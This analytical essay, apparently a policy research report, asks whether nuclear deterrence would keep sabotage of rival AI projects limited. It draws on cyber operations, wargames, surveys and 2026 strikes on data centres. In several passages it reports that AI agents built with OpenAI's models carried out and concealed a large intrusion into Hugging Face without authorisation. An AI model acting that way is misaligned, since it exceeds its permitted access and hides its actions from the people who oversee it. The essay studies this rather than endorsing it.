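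North Korean engineers would have had the same problem. They could see that a missile had failed but might not have been able to tell an attack from a faulty part, which would have left their government without a clear reason to retaliate. After March 2017 the government had a public report of sabotage against some of its most valued weapons. It is not known to have retaliated, and that July it tested its first intercontinental missile. This is modest evidence that a nuclear-armed state can tolerate interference with an important project. But North Korea was far weaker than the United States and could not yet reliably strike American cities, so mutual vulnerability can't explain its restraint.

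In 2014 President Obama publicly blamed North Korea for a damaging cyberattack on Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about Kim Jong Un. Some experts disputed the evidence, but his government imposed sanctions. Stephan Haggard and Jon Lindsay, in a paper for the East-West Center, treat the attack as an extension of the stability-instability paradox. North Korea had long provoked South Korea while the risk of a general war there stayed low, and it now did something similar to a company on American soil. An AI company is also a private target, but the United States would care far more about losing a leading AI model than about losing a film studio's files.

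### Access kept for later

The hackers whom security researchers call Volt Typhoon broke into American ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure, including sites in US Pacific territories. Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025) describes them as preparing for a future conflict, and they had not disrupted anything by the time it was published. American agencies issued public warnings and removed some of the hackers' access.

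China had denied involvement and blamed a criminal group. But at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, the Wall Street Journal reported. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* says this startled the Americans. "Acknowledged" may be too strong, since the Journal's report, quoted in the security expert Bruce Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, calls the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them for a tacit admission. The account comes from unnamed people, and China has not confirmed it.

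If the Americans understood correctly, China was using its access as a warning, much as a government might on the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder. But this kind of warning tends to destroy the threat behind it, because the owner of a hacked network can remove the intruder, whereas watching a missile silo doesn't make the missile less dangerous. The United States had also suffered no damage to avenge, so it could sensibly respond by improving its own security instead of retaliating.

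In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security made a similar accusation, saying that the US National Security Agency had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time. Banks, power grids, telephone networks and the armed forces need accurate time, so a serious fault at the center could spread widely. The ministry said that the operation had begun in 2022 with the theft of data from employees and that China had stopped it. The US government did not confirm the accusation and called China the greater cyber threat. Most of the public evidence comes from Chinese agencies, and neither side has described any disruption of the time signal.

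These intrusions are weaker evidence for the paradox than they first appear. They suggest that both governments see attacks on civilian systems as an option in a war. The paradox makes a stronger prediction, that rivals with secure nuclear forces will be tempted to damage each other in peacetime, and neither government is known to have used its access to do so.

### Why deterrence pushes rivals into cyberspace

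Cyberspace adds options less severe than the small conflicts Snyder had in mind. Lindsay and Gartzke argue in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2016) that when deterrence blocks one kind of attack, a challenger looks for another. In the Second World War, Germany turned to submarines because Britain's surface fleet was too strong. In the Cold War, when even conventional war looked too damaging, rivals moved to areas "where aggression could more safely be contemplated".

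If fear of nuclear war pushes rivals towards conventional conflict, and fear of conventional war pushes them on towards hacking, then a rise in cyberattacks is partly a sign that deterrence is working. The number of hostile acts could rise while the violence falls. *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay on the U.S. Army's site, goes further and proposes that cyber conflict has taken the place of the minor physical clashes that the paradox predicts, with far less loss of life. India and Pakistan fought with missiles in May 2025, which makes this claim harder to believe.

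Lindsay and Gartzke think cyberspace suits deception better than war, an idea they develop in their later book, *Elements of Deterrence*. Gartzke had already argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberattacks alone can't conquer territory and can rarely force a government to give way. He expected them to support other kinds of force and to favour states that were already powerful. If he is right, a weaker state could not count on hacking to overcome an American lead in AI.

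*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that if one state secretly gains the ability to disrupt its rival's nuclear command, war becomes more likely in a crisis because both sides think they are strong. The first state becomes more confident and demands more. The rival doesn't know about the intrusion, so it still trusts its own forces and refuses to give way. The first state could persuade it only by revealing the intrusion, and the rival would then repair the weakness.

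An AI project could produce the same misunderstanding. In the earlier model of MAIM, the builder gains 400 if it finishes the project, the rival gains 400 if it stops the project, and each side loses 10,000 in a nuclear war. Suppose sabotage carries a 1% chance of nuclear war, which is an expected loss of 100. The rival has hidden access that gives it an 80% chance of stopping the project, so it expects to gain 320 and is willing to attack. The builder thinks the rival's chance is only 30%. It therefore expects to gain 280 by continuing, which is more than 100, so it continues. If it knew the true figure, it would expect to gain only 80 and would stop. The rival can't prove its ability without losing it, so its threat doesn't deter the builder, and it attacks.

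Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can be stabilising or dangerous, depending on the circumstances. Since the Cold War ended, cyber capabilities have often worked as a pressure-release valve, they argue, because they let leaders act against a rival without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities could make matters worse, and the change might come quickly. The restraint that followed Volt Typhoon is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the United States found the same intruders during a blockade of Taiwan.

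### Slow, weak or hard to control

Cyber operations may also stay small because larger ones are hard to carry out. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* compares hacking with older kinds of subversion, in which spies secretly enter an institution and turn it against its owners. Both depend on secrecy and on a system someone else designed. An attacker wants to work quickly, cause serious effects and keep control of them, but more of one usually means less of the others. Haste leads to mistakes, larger operations are easier to discover, and careful control takes time.

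Maschmeyer tested this on five cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that researchers attribute to Russian-backed hackers. He measured how long each operation took, from the start of development to its end.

| Operation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption; Ukraine recovered within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power cut; Ukraine recovered within 6 hours |
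| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial disruption; Ukraine recovered within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting loss of data, and damage well beyond the intended targets |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Brief disruption of about 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

NotPetya and BadRabbit, the last two operations, show the trade-off most clearly because they used largely the same code. NotPetya did the most damage of the five, but its makers lost control of it. They kept much better control of BadRabbit, but it took twice as long and achieved almost nothing. The second attack on the power grid took two and a half years to prepare, and its effects lasted a little over an hour.

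Maschmeyer found that Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine contributed little or nothing to Russia's goals, even though Ukraine should have been an easy target. Russian spies had penetrated its institutions, many of its factories used Russian technology, and the hackers had years to practise. But the test covers only one attacker and one victim, and Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, argues that the conclusion ignores several important factors. In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) maintains that cyber operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. Stopping a rival from reaching superintelligence would be both an important and an urgent goal.

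Cyber operations may not be the safest choice. According to a Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's book, he found that they are often less effective than traditional subversion and sometimes more likely to cause escalation.

Maschmeyer makes a partial exception for nuclear-armed rivals that expect a military confrontation, with the United States and China as his main example. The danger of nuclear war makes conventional force too risky for them, so even an inefficient cyber operation might be worthwhile, especially to the side that thinks it is losing. This is close to the stability-instability paradox. But Maschmeyer adds that such operations can change the balance of power only slightly, which would matter only if the two sides were closely matched and neither was growing exponentially. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, as supporters of MAIM fear, a small delay might not be enough.

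### What the non-nuclear cases add

Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented cyber operation that physically damaged a rival's strategic project. Maschmeyer notes that it took about five years to develop. A security firm in Belarus found the malware in 2010 after it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond the plant. Lindsay and Gartzke describe the operation as an American attempt to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war, and no war followed. Iranian hackers later attacked American banks, which many analysts saw as retaliation.

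Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Ukraine when hackers attacked its power grid. Maschmeyer's explanation applies both to these cases and to those between nuclear-armed rivals, so it needs fewer assumptions than the stability-instability paradox.

The choice of victims also counts against the paradox. Governments aimed the most destructive known cyber operations, Stuxnet and NotPetya, at states without nuclear weapons. They have mostly spied on nuclear-armed states, prepared for later attacks on them, or interfered in ways that could pass for ordinary failures. Nuclear weapons might deter serious sabotage as well as open war. But nuclear-armed states also tend to have better security and better intelligence services, and an attack that succeeded completely might still be secret.

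The NotPetya malware is the best evidence that a nuclear-armed state would tolerate expensive damage from another. It spread from Ukraine to companies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, and a White House assessment put the total cost at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and Washington imposed sanctions the next month. Neither used force. The damage to American companies was probably unintended, many victims shared it, and they could rebuild within weeks. An attack aimed at one leading AI developer would look more hostile even if it did less damage.

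### How AI changes the trade-offs

In 2021, Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers explore networks and control operations that spread widely, but also to help defenders detect them. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents built with OpenAI's models showed that AI systems can now do more than assist attackers. They can carry out and conceal a large intrusion themselves, which once required a team of skilled people.

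The most important change for AI rivals may be faster sabotage. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to nine months, while Stuxnet took five years and the second attack on Ukraine's power grid took 31 months. At that pace, a rival might finish or abandon a project before the attack on it was ready. If AI made such work ten times faster, to take an illustrative figure, an operation like Stuxnet would take six months and one like the power-grid attack about three. Sabotage would then be fast enough to be useful in an AI race.

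OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a large, well-hidden operation that OpenAI had neither wanted nor authorised. One incident can't prove a general rule, but Maschmeyer's theory would predict this outcome if AI increased the speed and scale of hacking faster than people learned to control it. A government that used such agents against one data centre might find them in a hospital, or in a military network it had meant to leave alone.

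Defenders gain from AI too, and the leading developer may gain most, because it can use its best models to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has those models. That would fit Gartzke's expectation that cyber capabilities favour states that are already ahead. It would also make sabotage hardest for the weaker state, which has the strongest motive to try it, though that state might still find a way in through a supplier or an employee.

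AI projects are also unusually open to sabotage that leaves nothing visibly broken. Researchers often can't explain why one training run works better than another, so an attacker could make a promising method look disappointing and persuade the victim to drop it. That might delay the victim more than a power failure would. Such an attack would probably carry little risk of escalation, because the victim wouldn't know it had happened. But the attacker would find it almost as hard to tell whether the attack had worked, and might be tempted to do something more obvious.

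### Accidents that look like sabotage

A government that secretly damages a rival's project relies on the rival to mistake the attack for an accident, but it is more dangerous for the rival to mistake an accident for an attack. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes three ways cyber operations could cause unintended escalation between nuclear-armed states: a victim could mistake spying for the start of an attack, malicious software could accidentally spread into systems connected with nuclear weapons, or a state could blame its main rival for a third party's actions.

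All three could happen around an AI data centre, especially one that also did military work. Russia, for example, might damage an American project and let the United States blame China.

Investigators often attribute an attack partly by asking who wanted something from the victim. An attacker seeking a concession has to reveal what it wants, which narrows the list of suspects. Sabotage meant only to cause delay comes with no demand. But in a race between two countries, each is the obvious beneficiary of any fault in the other's project, so an accusation is easy to believe even without evidence.

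Acton's list does not include damaging intrusions that autonomous AI agents carry out without orders, the kind of accident that the US-China incident channel is mainly for. If American agents got into a Chinese data centre this way, investigators would find a skilful intrusion from the United States and signs that the intruders had covered their tracks. They would expect the same evidence from deliberate sabotage, so it would hardly help them tell the two apart.

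An American message through the channel might add little, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of deliberate sabotage at 70%, and think the United States would call the incident an accident 95% of the time if it was one and 80% of the time if it was sabotage. Hearing the explanation should then lower their estimate only to about 66%. The estimate would barely change as long as the 95% and the 80% stayed close together.

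Better evidence would have to be something a saboteur could not easily produce, such as complete records of the test made before the intrusion, or the company's prompt warning to its other victims. The Hugging Face incident was easier to explain because OpenAI and its victim were both Western companies with little reason to suspect an act of war. According to War on the Rocks, players in experiments and simulations have been reluctant to escalate over cyber acts alone. Chinese officials who showed the same reluctance would have time to examine the records. But if the fault had stopped China's most important training run during a crisis over Taiwan, they might think they had no time to wait for the records.

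## Wargames, survey experiments and simulations

Researchers cannot rerun a real crisis with one fact changed, but they can do so with an invented one. In a survey experiment, they give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same story and compare the answers. In a wargame, small teams play leaders or military planners, argue about what to do and agree on a plan. A survey can reach thousands of people, who each spend a few minutes on it alone, while a wargame reaches far fewer but lets researchers hear why a team made its choice. Participants in both face no real consequences for their mistakes.

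Political scientists have used wargames, survey experiments and simulations mainly to test whether cyberattacks provoke less retaliation than physical attacks, which bears on whether sabotage would stay limited. The experiments provide less evidence on whether nuclear weapons make sabotage tempting. A direct test would compare rivals that have nuclear weapons with rivals that don't, but the leading experiments on cyber escalation vary other factors.

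### A firebreak between cyber and physical attack

*Testing the Firebreak* (2026) explains that strategists use the word *firebreak* for the conceptual barrier between conventional and nuclear war. A similar barrier may exist between cyber and physical attacks. If so, a country would retaliate less for a hacked power plant than for a bombed one, even if the damage were the same, so a saboteur would be safer using a cyberattack. Alternatively, people may judge an attack only by its effects.

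Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this on almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, they explained that each respondent read about a cyberattack, an air strike or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure in the United States, and that the consequences of the attack also varied. Slides by Schneider (2018) list nine scenarios, all attacks on a power plant, which combine the three kinds of attack with economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout.

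In Kreps and Schneider's survey, when an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents were willing to retaliate with air strikes for a cyberattack, 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks has a margin of error of about 12 points, assuming that each of the nine scenarios was read by an equal number of people, about 120. Their general finding, that Americans support less retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks with the same consequences, is more reliable than any one of these percentages. They reported it again in a 2019 journal article, according to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of the same question.

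Nobody is sure why people make this distinction. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may not be able to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, because none has. It is also harder to identify a hacker than to see who launched a missile, and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later. Hacking may also be less frightening than bombs, although *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research that found similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism.

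If people hold back from retaliating against cyberattacks because they have never experienced a deadly one, their restraint might not survive the first. If they hold back because they doubt who did it, their restraint would be weak after sabotage in a two-country AI race, where each side would immediately suspect the other. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) ran experiments on deniability with American military cadets, who are closer to the people who would plan a response.

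Even with a firebreak, 42% support for bombing another country is high, and a president who wanted to retaliate would not be defying an overwhelming majority. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, also found that cyberattacks that cause American casualties dramatically increase support for air strikes, so people evidently care about an attack's effects as well as its means.

Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave likewise found that support for harsher retaliation rises steadily with the perceived severity of an attack, with "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks, according to The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022). The firebreak therefore seems only partial. A cyberattack gets a milder response than an equally harmful air strike, but a sufficiently harmful cyberattack could get a harsher response than a minor air strike. The same article, also published by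 Inkstick, reports that whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less. An attacker therefore shouldn't expect Americans to tolerate damage to a data centre because a private company owns it.

### Cyber options in a crisis

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano asked whether people become more aggressive when they can respond with cyber operations. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019), they report a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised Green, an invented state in a territorial dispute with its rival, Purple. Both states had nuclear weapons and were about equally strong in their region. The crisis had four versions, which differed in whether it began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose cyber responses.

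Only about one in ten of Jensen and Valeriano's respondents recommended escalation. Russians did so most often (15.8%) and Israelis least (5.5%). Outside Russia, neither the cyber incident nor the cyber options seemed to change respondents' willingness to escalate, and Russians who had cyber options chose de-escalation more often than expected. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, and 66 did when they had them. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations give governments a way out of a crisis, because leaders can respond without using their armed forces.

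Giving people cyber options does not always lead them to choose a mild response. The few Israelis who wanted to escalate chose limited military strikes more often than expected when they had cyber options. Among Russians who chose an escalatory cyber response, the most popular was an attack on the rival's nuclear command, which 24 people picked. These numbers are too small to show a national tendency.

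Jensen and Valeriano think escalation may have been rare because both states had nuclear weapons, or because respondents were seeing the crisis for the first time. The survey can't separate these explanations, since both conditions were present in every version. It also stopped after one decision. A real government would have to decide again after seeing its rival's response, and a limited exchange can become a larger one at that stage.

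### Exploits against nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) let players attack the systems that control a rival's nuclear weapons. They ran the same wargame repeatedly with 580 players in 115 teams, in the United States, Norway, Thailand, Argentina and online. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

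The researchers told some teams that they had an exploit, a way to use a flaw in the neighbour's computer systems. It would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long. They told other teams that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and some had neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
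|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

All the teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. Many scholars had expected the danger to come from vulnerable states, because a government that feared losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them early. If the four groups were about the same size, nine or ten teams used nuclear weapons. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all of those teams would come from the half with exploits is well below 1%. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about three teams.

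The exploit seems to have made players overconfident. The briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to believe in their own exploit and play down the neighbour's. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plan anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

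Many players chose the exploit because they thought it was a "less escalatory option", partly due to its secrecy. They trusted a secret act to stay limited, which is close to the belief that makes sabotage tempting under the paradox, but they aimed it at the target most likely to frighten a nuclear-armed rival. Officials in earlier American wargames were more careful. According to Jensen and Valeriano, Schneider's study of games held between 2011 and 2016 found that players used offensive cyber capabilities only after conventional strikes, and worried that doing so would increase the risk of nuclear escalation.

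But the exploit gave players both a covert weapon and the prospect of suspending the neighbour's ability to retaliate, which would remove the mutual vulnerability the paradox depends on. Some of their boldness probably came from the hope of disarming the neighbour.

Vulnerable teams were more cautious about nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted that their own would work. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had encouraged nuclear restraint. But some teams also took more dangerous precautions, such as giving junior commanders the authority to launch or planning to automate the decision. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command system succeeded. A saboteur who accidentally broke into that system while looking for something else could have started a nuclear war that no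 one in the cabinet had decided to fight.

That danger would increase if AI projects and military systems shared a network. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that entangled and complex networks make inadvertent escalation more likely. It also argues that highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, because they depend so heavily on a few points.

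The wargame had no opposing team, so nobody learned how the neighbour would have reacted. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, to see whether even an extreme case would change behaviour. The results show what people plan when they believe they have an excellent cyber weapon, but not whether the plans would have worked or how many of the crises would have ended in nuclear war.

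### Losing a machine or losing a crew

Governments may show restraint after cyberattacks partly because these attacks usually kill nobody. If so, they might be equally restrained after a physical attack that only destroyed machines. Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this in *Wargame of Drones* with 28 people who had military experience, most of them serving in the American armed forces. They formed seven teams of American military planners. An invented country, Katunia, shot down a reconnaissance drone in four teams' games and a crewed American reconnaissance plane in the other three, killing all four people on board. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

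All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a one in 35 chance that the three proposals all came from the crewed-aircraft teams. A separate survey of 158 American officers supports this result. The officers wanted harsher retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths can't be the whole explanation.

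The players' conversations help to explain the difference. One player called the drone, a Predator that cost about $4 million, "a mostly disposable asset", and that player's team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". But an army officer said the United States could send in special forces or carry out a strike if it had lost an extremely sensitive aircraft. A leading AI data centre is also a machine, but its owner is unlikely to consider it disposable. If its loss seemed to put the country's future at risk, the response might be large even though nobody had died.

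Lin-Greenberg finds a similar contrast in real events. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Jensen and Valeriano describe the second response as cyberattacks and economic threats, "not military force". Both accounts can be right if Jensen and Valeriano mean force against Turkey itself, but whether researchers judge a response to be restrained depends heavily on which actions they count.

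Restraint after the loss of machines can also invite attacks on them. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that people may be readier to shoot down a drone because they expect little retaliation. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The stability-instability paradox predicts a similar pattern, but this one results from the lack of human casualties and doesn't require nuclear weapons. By this logic, the remote data centres that supporters of MAIM recommend look like tempting targets.

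### Red Kraken and other machine players

In a July 2026 exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a group of American lawmakers defended the United States against an AI agent that played China. Jensen and Emily Harding wrote about the exercise in CSIS's *Red Kraken*. The agent had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, Chinese forces were effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing to disrupt the transport networks that American troops would need.

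Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten kinds of target. Five were traditional, such as ports, railways and airports, and five belonged to the AI systems that increasingly run transport. A side won a target by having three more tokens on it than the other side. The Americans spread their defences, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. In the second move, Red Kraken also attacked logistics software and the services that connect shipping companies with their customers. In the third, it attacked undefended AI logistics software and tried to corrupt the information that people used to make decisions.

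The scoring helped an attacker that could see the defences before it moved. Suppose each side had 30 tokens. If the Americans put three on every target, the agent could put six on each of five targets and win all five. Red Kraken's success was therefore partly due to the rules. The exercise still illustrates a real problem for defenders, who have to protect many systems while the attacker chooses a few.

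Corrupting an AI system's data resembles one way of sabotaging an AI project, but the agent was trying to delay an army rather than stop China's rival from building a more powerful model. The American team allocated defences, so the exercise provides no evidence about how Washington would retaliate. Jensen and Harding recommend that future exercises vary the risk of escalation. Their claim that the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing goes too far, because nobody has compared the agent's choices with those of Chinese leaders in the same crisis.

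Researchers also have language models play national leaders, as the British strategist Kenneth Payne did in a 2026 study of simulated nuclear crises. Such simulations are cheap to run again with one detail changed, and they may reveal an option that human players have overlooked. But 1,000 runs of the same model are closer to repeated answers from one adviser than to answers from 1,000 leaders. The model also doesn't risk losing cities or a political career, and it may have learned its strategy partly from Schelling and fictional wars. Changing its instructions or training can make it more aggressive.

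Model behaviour would matter directly if governments relied on models for advice in a crisis. The best way to study their influence is to watch officials and models work together. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental wargames of this kind to show how teams of people and machines behave under pressure.

### When the project seems decisive

The strongest reason not to apply the cyber firebreak to a decisive AI project comes from the wargame on nuclear command. In the first scenario, a crisis over a disputed region, 45% of teams that had an exploit and were not vulnerable to one used it. Among teams that were also vulnerable, about half that share did, so the fear of a reply in kind seems to have deterred some of them. In the second scenario, the neighbour had invaded the players' own country, and they took much greater risks. The deterrent disappeared,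 with vulnerable teams using their exploits slightly more often than the others (92% against 82%). The share of all teams that raised nuclear alerts rose from 33% to 81%.

A government that lost an AI project it thought it needed to survive might feel more like the players in the second scenario than like someone answering a survey about a power plant. The comparison is imperfect, because an invasion is visible and deadly, while sabotage might leave no sign except a failed training run. The public might never hear of the sabotage, so a firebreak in public opinion would do little to restrain leaders who knew, and public pressure wouldn't push them to retaliate.

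Lin-Greenberg's teams spent most of their time discussing how to prevent the next attack, and less time on anger or revenge. Leaders who reasoned the same way would ask what their rival could do next now that their own AI project was lost. If they expected the rival to gain lasting domination, they would have a strong reason to respond even to an attack that killed nobody. They might sabotage the rival's project in return, which could restore the balance without a war, or they might decide that only a physical strike would be certain to work.

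A better test would have one team build an advanced AI project and another decide whether to sabotage it. Both sides would have nuclear weapons in some games and neither would in others. The builders would have to respond to any damage before learning whether it was an accident. Researchers could also vary how important the players believed the project to be. The scenario exercise that CNAS recommends would cover part of this, since American officials would practise deciding when to intervene against a Chinese project. It would be more informative if another team, including specialists on China, then decided how Beijing would respond.

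## Physical attacks on data centres in 2026

In 2026, five governments attacked data centres during two wars. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf, the United States and Israel struck some in Tehran, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's. Leaders had to respond to real losses, which players in a wargame never face. But no nuclear-armed state struck a data centre inside another, so the attacks are only indirect evidence about the United States and China.

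### Iranian strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. The next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes a devastating fire, power cuts and further damage as firefighters put out the flames. A drone also damaged a third Amazon centre, in Bahrain, but it may have landed nearby and been meant for something else. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran aimed at the two centres in the Emirates, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target.

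Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the attacks and said the centres supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that it was unclear whether the centres had military uses or whether the strikes had hindered any military operation.

American and Israeli forces attacked data centres in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guards at about the same time, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian agency UNN. A CNN article, republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), mentions only one Iranian centre and describes the American attack on it as a response to Iran's. It is unclear from the two accounts which side hit a data centre first.

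Iran then widened its threats. The Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region, including some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. On 31 March Iranian state media named about a dozen American companies as targets. Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report of another strike on Amazon in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iran's claim the next day that it had hit an Oracle site in Dubai. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July, saying the company provided cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon declined to comment. By early August, CNN had counted at least five data centres in the Gulf region that Iran or the United States had attacked.

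Iran also threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a $30 billion project, but didn't attack it. According to Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the campus was originally planned to cover ten square miles, and the project is now reportedly under review. If the Iranian threat is the reason for the review, this is the clearest case so far of a government slowing a very large AI project by threatening it, which is roughly what supporters of MAIM expect threats to do. But Stargate's American partners can build in other countries, while a government that thought superintelligence would decide its future would find it much harder to abandon its own project.

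The threats continued in October, when Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) reported in early December that he had told CNN about a list of American economic targets in the region.

### Kyiv in September, Yandex in October

The Gulf strikes may not have been the first deliberate attacks on commercial data centres in wartime, although several accounts describe them that way. *Ruský Yandex hlásí po útoku ukrajinských dronů na jeho datacentrum výpadky služeb*, a Czech article on Lupa.cz based on reporting by the news agency AFP, says Russia had been systematically attacking Ukrainian data centres since the previous autumn.

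The attacks became much heavier in late September. On 23 September a Russian strike destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. About 100,000 households in and around the city temporarily lost internet access that day and the next. On 25 September a drone hit the offices of Datagroup, one of Ukraine's largest telecommunications companies, and killed four people. 444's *Internetszolgáltatók és adatközpontok elleni támadásokkal próbálják megbénítani Ukrajna digitális gazdaságát az oroszok* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian report, says Russia had never before attacked so many of these sites in so short a time.

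Russia gave a military reason for almost every strike. The Russian technology site CNews lists centres in Kyiv, including one owned by a bank, that Russia's defence ministry said processed intelligence, carried the Ukrainian army's internet traffic or connected Ukraine's secret services with other countries. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that people need these networks to receive warnings of missile attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

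Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine along with taxis, deliveries, payments and a cloud service that many other companies use. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*, drones struck a Yandex data centre at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on 8 October, another in Kaluga on 9 October and a third in the Vladimir region on 11 October. On 14 October Ukraine also hit a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in the Saratov region.

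For a few hours, nobody outside Ukraine's government could be sure that the first attack was aimed at a data centre. The Sasovo centre stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the Russian defence industry, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* said that either or both could have been the target. The next two strikes removed the doubt. An attack on an AI data centre that shared a site with a weapons supplier would create the same uncertainty, possibly while the victim was deciding how to respond.

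According to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a senior official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could play this game. American pressure may also have affected the choice of target. NDTV's *Ukraine Strike On 'Russian Google' Leaves Millions With No Access To Money* notes that Washington was urging Ukraine to stop attacking Russian energy sites, which made data centres a new target. Lindsay and Gartzke describe the same kind of switch in cyberspace.

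Ukraine's retaliation in kind did not stop the Russian attacks, if that was its aim. Russia stepped them up, and on the night of 2 December its drones hit a data centre in Dnipro. Vulnerability to the same kind of attack had not restrained Russia in September either, although Russia seems to have had more to lose. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site and so not a neutral one, argues that Ukraine's strikes did more damage because Russia's digital services are more centralised. Russian leaders may not have expected Ukraine to reach Yandex. Either way, neither government was deterred by the other's ability to wreck its data centres, though both were already fighting a war with much more at stake.

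### What the attacks destroyed, and for how long

Amazon's disruption has lasted longest. In September, six months after the first strikes, the company said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had stored at two of the damaged centres and nowhere else. It promised to replace the damaged equipment. By then, most customers had moved their work to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

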